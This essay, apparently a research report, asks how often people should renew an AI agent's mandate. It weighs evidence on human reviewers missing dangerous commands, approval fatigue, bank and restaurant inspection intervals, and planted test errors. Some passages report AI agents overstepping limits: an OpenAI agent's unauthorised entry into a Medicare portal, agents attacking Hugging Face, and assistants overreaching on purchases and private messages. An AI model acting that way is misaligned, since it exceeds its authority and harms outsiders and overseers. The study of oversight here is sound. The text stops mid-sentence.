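The square-root formula assumes that a renewal catches every fault, and the reversal-window rule assumes that the catch rate stays the same however often the principal renews. If people look less carefully when they approve more often, shortening the interval gains less than either predicts and could even leave faults running for longer. People who supervise coding agents approve almost everything, but they are approving individual commands, often seconds apart, and a longer renewal interval would help with only some of the likely causes of their high approval rate.

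### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post from August, reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, in which it asks to run a particular command. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents for a piece of work.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that approval is reflexive. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. The figure for plans is also inconclusive, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to ask for changes. To find out how closely people review requests, somebody has to show them one they should refuse.

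Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

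The decline fits the idea that repeated approval wears attention down. But a rate of 17% means about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start, so the number of prompts in the session can't explain most of the misses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own files.

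Anthropic has an interest in these results. The post announces that "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews commands instead of the user, will become the default on several of its plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study, so a low human score makes the product look better by comparison. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts and that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. It also warned against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

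Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A principal who finds renewals tiresome could similarly write a script that renews every mandate on its expiry date without review.

Experienced users still pay attention to the agent, though. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy compared new and experienced users of the same coding agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with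 5%. Anthropic attributes this to their having switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

That explanation is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. An interruption also doesn't mean the user found a fault. About a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study suggests that approvals alone understate how much attention people give, since some of it moves to monitoring.

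### Fatigue from volume

Too many decisions cause fatigue. Doctors and nurse practitioners face this problem with software that reminds them about vaccines, screening and tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders. Here the reflexive response is to dismiss the reminder, so a lower acceptance rate may indicate less attention.

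Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

These findings come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, and dismissing a repeated reminder is often the right decision. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept the other reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload.

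The results still suggest that the number of renewals in one sitting could matter more than the number in a year. A principal who renews thirty mandates on the first Monday of every month can compare the agents, but may be giving each one very little thought by the twentieth. Spreading the renewals over the month would shorten each sitting without lengthening the interval between renewals. Longer intervals would mean fewer decisions, but more activity to review at each one.

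Timing matters too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, clinicians typically reported dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. The grocer will probably treat a renewal request the same way if it arrives during the morning delivery, whether requests come weekly or quarterly.

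### Habituation to repeated requests

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen before. It depends on how familiar a request looks, so it can develop even when a person has few decisions to make. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on it.

In one study, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and looked at 260 images a day, 160 of which were security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied in colour, symbol or movement. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points at which a person's gaze came to rest. People made fewer fixations each time a warning reappeared, and activity fell in brain areas that process images. Attention partly recovered overnight, but the average number of fixations still fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Changing the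 appearance of the warnings slowed the decline.

The other experiment measured what people did. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones. The researchers had told them not to install any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. Students saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, more than a third of which listed a dangerous permission. They refused 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 64% at the end. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, compared with 76% for those whose warnings kept changing. Students were also more likely to refuse a dangerous app after a break of at least a day.

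This is the most useful evidence on habituation for someone setting a renewal interval. The experiment lasted for weeks and randomly assigned students to fixed or changing warnings. Dangerous apps were common, so rarity can't explain the decline, and students could easily refuse one because there were others to choose from. Students in both groups could have concluded that the warnings didn't matter after installing a dangerous app and seeing nothing bad happen, so that doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups.

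Ancker and colleagues found less sign of habituation. They followed six new reminders from their launch, and acceptance didn't decline over time. But they also cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Lengthening the interval for a single agent might do little to reduce habituation. By the end of Vance and colleagues' field experiment, the average student had seen about 71 warnings. A grocer who renews one mandate a month would need almost six years to see that many renewal screens. A principal with thirty agents, each renewed monthly, would see them in about ten weeks, and renewing one of the thirty less often would only slightly reduce the number of screens. Changing the screen's appearance may help at any interval, especially if the changes reflect what the agent has done. The screen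 could open with whatever differs most from last time, such as a new product or a wholesaler whose share of orders has doubled.

### Expecting to find nothing

People also miss things they rarely see. For *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people in a laboratory to look for an object in cluttered pictures. People missed the object 7% of the time when half the pictures contained it and 30% of the time when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

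Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that it also affects radiologists and airport screeners, and calls it stubborn.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a grocer who has caught three cases of overspending may quickly notice a fourth but still miss a wholesaler's new use of a product code.

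Some of these misses come from answering too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A renewal could give the grocer a similar chance by taking effect the next morning and letting him or her withdraw it until then.

A fault is more likely to be present at a renewal when the interval is longer. Suppose that the grocer's agent develops a fault once every 20 months on average and that each renewal clears any fault present. There will be a fault at about 1% of weekly renewals, 5% of monthly ones and 14% of quarterly ones. If a renewal works like a visual search, the grocer should be more alert at the quarterly renewals. But faults are more common at those renewals only because they have had longer to build up, which renewal is meant to prevent.

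Planting harmless errors would give reviewers something to find without delaying the discovery of real faults. With the grocer's agreement, the vendor could occasionally add a false line to the summary, such as an order for 480 pots of yoghurt that nobody had placed, and reveal it after the grocer had decided. Anthropic's test similarly changed the text of a prompt but not the command that ran. Planted errors would also let the principal measure how often reviewers catch errors, which the principal otherwise has to guess.

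### The cost of refusing

Approval can also become reflexive when the principal has no fallback. A grocer with no other way to order stock on Monday morning will renew the mandate before reading the summary.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a similar pressure on people who use coding agents. A permission prompt stalls the agent until the user answers, so users often approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off. Even a careful user may have too little information to refuse. In one of their examples, an agent asks to build a program, and a malicious component hidden in the project then reads the user's private login key. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, so reading it carefully would not reveal the problem.

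Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed their effects. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and needed less input from the user. The result supports replacing many uninformative approvals with fewer reviews of what the agent has changed. A renewal can work this way if the user sees the orders the agent has placed and their outcomes, instead of only being asked whether to continue.

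With a longer interval, a principal faces the pressure to approve less often, but the pressure at each renewal is no lower. It may be higher, because staff have had longer to forget how to do the work themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skills and awareness they need to intervene. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation and doesn't test renewal intervals.

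Making it easier to refuse renewal would help more. The grocer could place one week's orders by hand every few months, to stay in practice and see whether the shop can manage without the agent. The mandate could also allow a short extension with a lower spending limit, so that the grocer has time to investigate a problem without running out of stock.

### When fewer decisions were worse

In an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people with fewer decisions to make made worse ones. This suggests that the number of decisions isn't the main problem.

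Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan calls these seven "overreach".

Some participants approved or denied all 18 actions themselves. Others decided only ten, including all seven cases of overreach, after an AI model had allowed the other eight, which were harmless. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

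| How participants gave permission | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| After a review by an AI model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Under their own advance rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between advance rules and AI review was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

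Most of the advance rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted about most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under advance rules, a person explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

It isn't clear why these participants approved so much. Part of the difference in approval rates arises because participants who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see any prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. That can't explain the difference in how much overreach was blocked, because that measure also includes automatic blocks. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan describes the analysis of approvals as exploratory and doesn't claim to have found the cause.

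The experiment has other limits. Yan recruited extra people for the advance-rules group after the original random assignment, although the gap was larger, at 25 points, among the 94 participants recruited before then. Participants weren't risking their own money or messages. They took about 11 minutes on average, and 18 prompts were probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would respond to hundreds.

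Even so, asking people to make fewer decisions doesn't always improve the ones they make. Cutting the number of prompts by about 40% didn't make people more likely to refuse overreach. People don't always resent being asked, either, since most participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment preferred the intermediate checks. A principal who renews a mandate by telling the agent to carry on and ask if anything comes up is choosing "ask" again, and may later approve actions that the renewal should have ruled out.

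Yan's data also show how to recognise reflexive approval, by comparing approval rates for necessary actions and overreach. People who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach. That gap shows that many of them were examining the actions, which their overall approval rate of about 73% across all 18 actions doesn't show.

### How steeply the catch rate has to fall

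The retailer's cost model can now include imperfect reviews. Let *d* be the catch rate, because *c* already stands for the cost of a renewal in that model. With independent misses, the earlier formula for the average length of a fault becomes *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), and

cost per day = *c*/*T* + *raT*(1/*d* − 1/2).

The cost is lowest at

*T* = √(*c*/(*ra*(1/*d* − 1/2))).

When every renewal catches every fault, *d* is 1 and the best interval is about 16 days, as before. The best interval falls to about 10 days with a catch rate of 60%, and to just under 7 with 30%. If the catch rate is low but doesn't depend on the interval, the retailer should therefore renew more often.

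The argument for a longer interval holds only if each renewal catches a smaller share of faults when renewals are more frequent. If each weekly renewal catches 60% of faults, the average fault lasts about 8.2 days. If each daily renewal catches only 10%, the average fault lasts 9.5 days, slightly longer despite seven times as many renewals. At 15%, the daily average falls to about 6.2 days, which is shorter than the weekly one. The two schedules break even when each daily renewal catches just under 12% of faults.

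More generally, cutting the interval to 1/*k* of its length makes faults last longer only if the new catch rate is below

1/(*k*/*d* − (*k* − 1)/2),

where *d* is the catch rate at the original interval. The table gives this threshold for three changes.

| Catch rate at the longer interval | Halving the interval | Four weeks to one week | One week to one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 29% | 17% |
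| 60% | 35% | 19% | 12% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 5% |

So shortening the interval backfires only if the catch rate falls steeply, though it doesn't have to fall quite in proportion to the interval. If the catch rate starts at 80%, halving the interval backfires if the rate drops below 50%, even though half the original rate would be 40%.

The experiments give some idea of how large a decline is realistic. Among the students whose warnings always looked the same, refusals of dangerous apps fell from 87% to 55%. If halving a renewal interval caused the same drop, faults would last about as long as before. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers would cancel out the benefit of renewing about 3.6 times as often. Neither experiment varied the spacing between requests, so these comparisons suggest only that a modest increase in frequency might bring no benefit. They give no reason to think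 that renewing ten times as often would make faults last longer.

A shorter interval can also cost more than it saves, even when it finds faults sooner. In the example where each daily renewal catches 15% of faults, the average fault ends two days earlier than with weekly renewal. For the retailer, that prevents about $8 of harm a day, but daily renewals at $500 each would cost about $430 a day more than weekly ones. Daily renewal would make sense only if a quick look cost much less than a full review and still caught 15% of faults.

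Assuming that misses are independent also makes frequent renewal look better. In one part of *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same search displays twice. Because some targets were harder to see than others, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were independent.

Faults probably differ in the same way. Suppose a weekly renewal catches 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average catch rate is still 60%, but the average fault lasts about 12 days, compared with 8 if every fault had a 60% chance of being caught, because the hard ones stay hidden longer. A second reviewer or a different report might catch more of the hard faults than another look at the same summary.

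### From prompts to monthly renewals

Prompts that arrive seconds apart are weak evidence about monthly renewals. A prompt interrupts other work, usually over an unimportant step, but the grocer can set aside time for a monthly renewal. In that respect a renewal is more like reviewing a plan, and Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than prompts. But a plan is reviewed before the work begins, when it is easy to change, whereas refusing a renewal may disrupt a service the shop already relies on.

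Long gaps between renewals don't guarantee careful review either. The US renews its national emergency over Iran only once a year, and if any of those renewals were reflexive, the year between them didn't prevent it.

A vendor with many customers could measure the effect of the renewal interval directly. It could randomly assign willing customers to weekly or monthly renewal, plant one harmless error in each customer's summary after several months, and count how many people in each group noticed. With about 100 customers per group, the vendor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%.

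A grocer working alone can't learn as much. If a colleague planted ten errors over a year and the grocer caught six, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. That range is too wide to help the grocer choose between weekly and monthly renewal. But if the grocer caught none of the ten, the catch rate would very probably be below 26%, and the review itself would be the first thing to change.

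## What is lost when renewal comes too late

A grocer who finds weekly renewals tedious could switch to quarterly ones and give each a whole morning. The agent would then run for three months at a time on a decision nobody revisits. Faults would last longer, the agent might keep following the grocer's old plans after they had changed, and the grocer would remember less of what they need to judge the agent's work.

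### Faults, outdated wishes and lost knowledge

The easiest loss to calculate is the extra time that faults last. If each renewal catches 80% of the faults present, moving from weekly renewal to renewal every twelve weeks increases the average duration of a fault from about 5 days to 63.

A change in what the principal wants is harder to spot, because the agent's record can look perfect. Suppose the grocer decides in May to replace the meat counter with ready meals, and tells the staff but forgets the agent. The agent keeps ordering meat within its limits and from the right wholesalers. Anyone who checks the orders against the mandate will approve them, even though the mandate is out of date, a case of what Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to compare the orders with what the grocer wants now.

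Suppose the grocer's wishes have a 3% chance each month of changing in a way that matters, and the change is discovered only at a renewal. The agent would spend about 16% of its time working to an outdated mandate with yearly renewal, and about 4% with quarterly renewal. A grocer who no longer wants the agent at all is better protected, because the mandate lapses if the grocer does nothing.

The reviewer's knowledge also fades. To judge an order for sixty trays of strawberries, the grocer needs to know how many the shop usually sells in June and why the agent changed wholesaler in April. The grocer will probably remember this after a week, but after a year has to work it out from old records or accept the agent's explanation. The reviewer may also be a different person by then. If one manager in five leaves each year, a newcomer will conduct about one yearly renewal in five, but fewer than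 one weekly renewal in 200.

There is less evidence about this loss than about the other two. An evaluation of micro1's interviewing agent is estimated to stay useful for five weeks, but that estimate concerns what a firm knows about an agent's reliability, not what a reviewer remembers.

### A longer interval makes a larger review

A review after twelve weeks has more to cover than a review after one. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole of a large organisation's codebase. The reviewer therefore lacks the necessary evidence unless it was recorded. Jarmak adds that reviewers were scarce even before agents began producing work for them to check.

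Suppose the grocer's agent orders 20 items a day, each recorded on its own line, and the grocer can read 200 lines carefully at one renewal. A week's orders take up 140 lines, so the grocer can read them all. After four weeks there are 560 lines, and the grocer reads 36% of them. If a fault shows on only one line in each interval, the catch rate equals the share of lines the grocer reads.

| Renewal interval | Lines to review | Share read | Average time until detection |
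|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 140 | 100% | 3.5 days |
| 4 weeks | 560 | 36% | 64 days |
| 8 weeks | 1,120 | 18% | 286 days |
| 12 weeks | 1,680 | 12% | 664 days |

Once the record is too long to read in full, doubling the interval between renewals makes the average fault last more than four times as long, because renewals come less often and each one is less likely to find the fault. If the agent orders *a* lines a day and the grocer reads *m* of them at each renewal, with *T* days between renewals, the chance that a renewal catches the fault is *m*/(*aT*), and the mean time until detection is *T*(*aT*/*m* − 1/2) days.

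The table describes an unfavourable kind of fault. A fault that instead shows on one line every week leaves more evidence as the interval grows. If it lasts a whole interval, the grocer has an 83% chance of reading at least one of those lines when the interval is four weeks and a 78% chance when it is twelve. Long intervals therefore most reduce the chance of detecting faults that leave few traces.

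The grocer could set aside enough time to read all 1,680 lines, but would probably pay less attention to the last few hundred, just as the clinicians dismissed more reminders when several arrived in one visit. Most people would use a summary instead, and a brief fault is harder to notice in a summary of a longer period. If one mistaken yoghurt order adds £220 to a weekly bill that is normally £1,500, the bill rises by 15%. The same order adds just over 1% to a twelve-week bill.

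Reviewers may catch a smaller share of problems when renewals are far apart, because there is too much to read, and also when renewals are close together, because reviewers stop looking. If so, the share is highest at some interval in between, but nobody seems to have measured that interval for an AI mandate.

### Banks examined every 12 or 18 months

The best evidence on changing the interval itself comes from American banks. Federal law requires examiners to visit each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 if the bank is well rated, well capitalised and below a certain size. Rezende and Wu (2013), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used the size limit as a natural experiment in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*. Examiners visit banks just under the limit less often than banks just over it, but the two groups should otherwise be very similar.

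Rezende and Wu used examinations from 1994 to 2012 and kept only banks that met every condition for the longer interval other than the limit on assets. Examinations were about 98 days further apart for banks just below the limit than for those just above it. In 2006 Congress raised the limit from $250 million to $500 million, which helped separate the effect of examinations from anything else that happens to banks at those sizes. The table gives the estimated effect, a year later, of holding examinations 100 days closer together.

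| Outcome | Average bank | Effect of a 100-day shorter interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in arrears or no longer earning interest, as a share of all loans | about 1% | 0.64 points lower |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | about 0.4% | 0.09 points lower |
| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of all loans | about 0.4% | 0.16 points lower |
| Return on shareholders' equity | about 12% | 1.68 points higher |

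After three years, the effect on profits had disappeared, but the share of bad loans was still 0.43 points lower. The results were similar for national banks alone, which have a single regulator.

A simple comparison of frequently and rarely examined banks showed almost no effect from more frequent exams. Regulators visit riskier banks more often, which hides any good the visits do. A vendor comparing customers who renew AI mandates weekly with those who renew quarterly could be misled in the same way, because worried customers probably renew more often.

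The direction of the estimated effect on bad loans is more convincing than its size, which is surprisingly large at well over half the average. The method also assumes that other differences between banks at $250 million and $500 million stayed the same over time, but Congress moved the limit shortly before the financial crisis. Emmons (2012), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, pointed out that an earlier version covered only small American banks and couldn't be generalised to large ones or to other countries.

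Later research on reduced supervision supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the interval. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a cut in oversight that the institutions' own condition hadn't caused. The institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close institutions that were already insolvent, which is similar to letting a fault continue after someone should have stopped it. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compared similar banks and found that those with more supervisory attention held safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less.

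What examiners can see also matters. Shin (2022), in *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, studied the move to remote examinations after covid-19 and concluded that on-site visits play a vital part in stopping banks from taking more risk.

Congress and the regulators have nevertheless kept extending the 18-month examination cycle to larger banks. When the asset limit rose above $500 million in 2016, more than 600 additional institutions could qualify, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The limit rose again in 2018, from $1 billion to $3 billion, a change the agencies believed "should not appreciably increase" the risk of small, simple banks deteriorating or failing (ABA Banking Journal, 2018). *US community banks get longer regulatory exam cycle* (Roland, 2026) reports that the limit rose to $6 billion for some institutions in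 September 2026.

Rezende and Wu's results give some reason to doubt the agencies' prediction, since all the banks in the study's sample met the other conditions for the longer interval. But the OCC can still examine a qualifying bank sooner if it sees a need, and a principal who grants an agent a longer interval should keep the same power.

### A trial with restaurants

*Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance* (Newbold, McKeary and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial in Hamilton, Ontario, that found no benefit from more frequent inspections. The researchers worked with the city's health department, which normally inspected high-risk food premises, such as full-service restaurants, three times a year. For 2006, they randomly assigned 110 premises to four inspections, another 110 to five, and the rest to the usual three.

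| Inspections in the year | Premises analysed | Critical infractions per inspection | Follow-up visits per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 242 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 76 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 56 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Critical infractions included food at unsafe temperatures. The rise from 0.16 to 0.21 wasn't statistically significant. Minor infractions were slightly more common in the four-inspection group, which Newbold and colleagues thought was probably an artefact of the small sample. They also regrouped the premises by the average gap between inspections and found no significant trend, although they wrote in their abstract that premises with longer gaps did better.

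The share of inspectors who expected more routine inspections to reduce the need for follow-up visits fell from 76% before the trial to about 40% afterwards.

The trial is weaker than its design suggests. Some premises closed or changed owners, and inspectors didn't manage all the extra visits. Newbold and colleagues moved premises that missed their inspection target into a lower-frequency group, so the groups they compared were no longer the randomised ones. Even so, a large improvement from more frequent inspections looks unlikely. A rough calculation from the infraction counts puts the infraction rate with five inspections between 9% lower and 74% higher than with three. Newbold and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised study in Ottawa-Carleton that found no improvement from more frequent inspections, although a smaller study elsewhere did find one.

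### Why banks and restaurants might differ

The Hamilton trial compared fairly short intervals. Even the restaurants inspected three times a year went only about four months between inspections, while the banks went 12 or 18. An earlier study of 30 Canadian restaurants, *The effects of inspection frequency and food handler education on restaurant inspection violations* (1995), found that violations were worse only when more than 12 months had passed since the last inspection. The study was very small and wasn't an experiment, but it fits the idea that once an interval is short enough, shortening it further doesn't help.

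The faults also differ in how long they last. A bad loan stays on a bank's books until the borrower pays or the bank writes it off. A fridge that is too warm one day may be cold the next and warm again a week later. The Hamilton figures suggest that many of the restaurants' hazards were temporary. Inspectors found about 0.46 critical infractions per restaurant over the year with three inspections and 0.98 with five. If hazards had lasted until an inspector found and cleared them, the yearly totals would have been about the same, because extra visits would only have found the same hazards sooner.

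Some faults in AI agents last until someone corrects them, and others end on their own. An agent that has misread its mandate will keep acting on the mistake, so a late renewal prolongs the harm. If a grocer's agent orders from an outdated price list on afternoons when a wholesaler's website is down, the problem ends when the site is back up, whether or not the grocer steps in. Extra renewals mostly give the grocer more chances to see this happen, and preventing it requires changing the agent.

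Anticipation may also matter, because a bank knows the rule that sets its examinations and can behave more cautiously before the examiners arrive. Hamilton didn't tell restaurant operators about the extra visits, and most didn't notice them. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* reports that certain critical violations became less common in restaurants that had an announced inspection, but not in those that didn't. With an AI agent, it is mainly the vendor who might take more care because a renewal is coming. If much of the effect on banks came from anticipation, an agent's principal should expect less from a shorter interval than Rezende and Wu's figures suggest.

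Bank examiners also have more power than restaurant inspectors to act on their findings. They discuss them with senior managers, rate the bank and can take formal action against it. One Hamilton inspector described restaurant operators with repeated critical infractions who weren't very concerned about doing better. Inspecting such a restaurant five times instead of three produces more reports without improving the kitchen.

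### Old access tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to reach data at more than 700 organisations, according to Kolhe (2026) in *AI Security*. The tokens belonged to Drift, a Salesloft marketing product whose AI chat agent connects to firms' customer-record systems. Each organisation had given Drift permission to connect, often months earlier. The attackers got into one of Salesloft's accounts between March and June and later took the tokens. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells tools for managing this kind of access, and uses the case to argue for permissions that expire.

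An earlier renewal date would have helped a customer that had stopped using Drift. If the permission had lapsed in May because nobody renewed it, and the lapse had cancelled the token, the attackers could not have used that token in August. This protection works even if nobody notices a problem. Kolhe cites a figure from OWASP, a software security organisation, that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. That average probably combines many credentials that firms cancel promptly with a few that stay active for years, and an expiry date would end the long-lived ones.

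A customer that still used Drift every day would have gained much less, because it would have seen a product working normally and renewed it. Kolhe notes that the attackers' activity also looked legitimate because the tokens were valid, so even a renewal in mid-August might have found nothing. Replacing the token at each renewal would have made older stolen copies useless, but intruders still inside Drift's systems could have taken the new one. Kolhe doesn't report how many of the 700 organisations had stopped using Drift, so we can't tell how many a shorter interval would have protected.

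### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medicine and opened both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

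| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

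OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the government described the impact as low. But the portal stayed online for 88 days with a weakness somebody else could have exploited.

No practical renewal interval would have prevented the breach, which happened within about an hour. An earlier renewal could at most have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, and only if the reviewer had seen evidence of it. Weekly renewals would have given OpenAI seven chances to find the breach in that time, but a reviewer with a summary of the agent's research might each time have seen only a question about medical spending and a reasonable answer.

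OpenAI already had the evidence, but it was buried in the records of billions of training and evaluation runs, which the company began searching after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By the time of a later parliamentary hearing, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A program that searched each week's records for attempts to get past access controls could have found the breach in June without any change to the renewal interval.

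Another 29 days passed between the documentation and the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Kwon agreed that without the email the breach might never have been discovered. Only the principal learns from a renewal, so harmed outsiders still depend on the principal to tell them.

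A principal can therefore improve how quickly anyone detects a fault without changing how often it decides, or the reverse. Some bank supervisors already do the first. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied software that the Central Bank of Brazil uses to supervise banks. After the software prompted contact with a bank, the bank revealed inconsistencies in its risk reporting and lent less to weaker borrowers.

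The grocer could also set an alert for any order ten times its usual size. Even with quarterly renewals, the alert would flag the 480 pots of yoghurt on the day of the order. The grocer's decision to close the meat counter wouldn't trigger it. Before shortening the renewal interval, the grocer could check whether a renewal report from the week of a past fault would have shown that fault.

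## What the rules give for the same agents, and how they combine

The four rules use different information, so they can give very different intervals for the same agent. Suppose a firm has one agent that orders stock, one that emails the public, and one that archives customer records and deletes those that look out of date. Each renewal costs $200 in staff time. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

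Under the firm's fixed calendar, mandates come up for renewal every quarter, or 91 days. Its risk tiers depend only on how much a fault costs per day. Renewal comes every 7 days if that cost is at least $500, every 28 days if it is at least $75, and every 91 days otherwise. The accumulation figures come from the square-root formula, and the reversal figures are the reversal window minus the response time. Both sets of figures assume for now that each renewal catches every fault.

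| | Stock ordering | Emailing the public | Archiving records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per day | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Harm per day while a fault lasts | $100 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Reversal window | 30 days (returns) | none | 14 days (backups) |
| Response time | 5 days | not applicable | 4 days |
| Interval: fixed calendar | 91 days | 91 days | 91 days |
| Interval: risk tier | 28 days | 7 days | 91 days |
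| Interval: accumulation | 20 days | 4.5 days | 63 days |
| Interval: reversal | 25 days | no interval works | 10 days |

### Why the intervals differ

The calendar rule sets the same renewal interval for every agent. Quarterly renewal of the email agent would cost the firm about $912 a day in reviews and harm, compared with $89 a day for renewal every 4.5 days. For the archiving agent, quarterly renewal costs only about 40 cents a day more than the best interval. But the firm keeps backups for 14 days, so it could find a fault 11 weeks after the first lost records had become unrecoverable.

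The accumulation interval depends on the fault rate multiplied by the daily harm. That product is 20 times as large for the email agent as for the stock agent, so the email agent's interval is about 4.5 times shorter. The reversal interval doesn't depend on the fault rate or the daily harm. If the archiving agent's fault rate doubled, its accumulation interval would fall from 63 days to 45, while its reversal interval would stay at 10. If the firm kept backups for 30 days, the reversal interval would rise to 26 days and the accumulation interval wouldn't change.

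The largest disagreement, over the archiving agent, arises because $50 a day is the cost of a fault while the firm can still restore the records. It leaves out what happens when the backups expire. Suppose that finding a fault too late costs an extra *L*. If the interval *T* is longer than 10 days, a share 1 − 10/*T* of faults comes to light too late, so

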